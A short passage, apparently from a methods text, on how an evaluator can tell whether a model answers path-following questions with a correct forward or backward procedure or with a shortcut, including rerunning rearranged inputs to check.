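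If two procedures fit equally well, as often happens on very short paths, the procedure entry should name both. The evaluator can then report that the model follows the edges without saying whether it works forward or backward.

The remainder should not automatically count as shortcut use, because the model may have solved some of those inputs with a correct procedure that the evaluator didn't include. To check, the evaluator can take the unexplained inputs that the model answered correctly, rearrange their edges so that the correct answer changes, and run the model again. If the model still answers correctly, the accepted set is probably missing a procedure, but if it repeats its old answers, it was probably relying on a shortcut.
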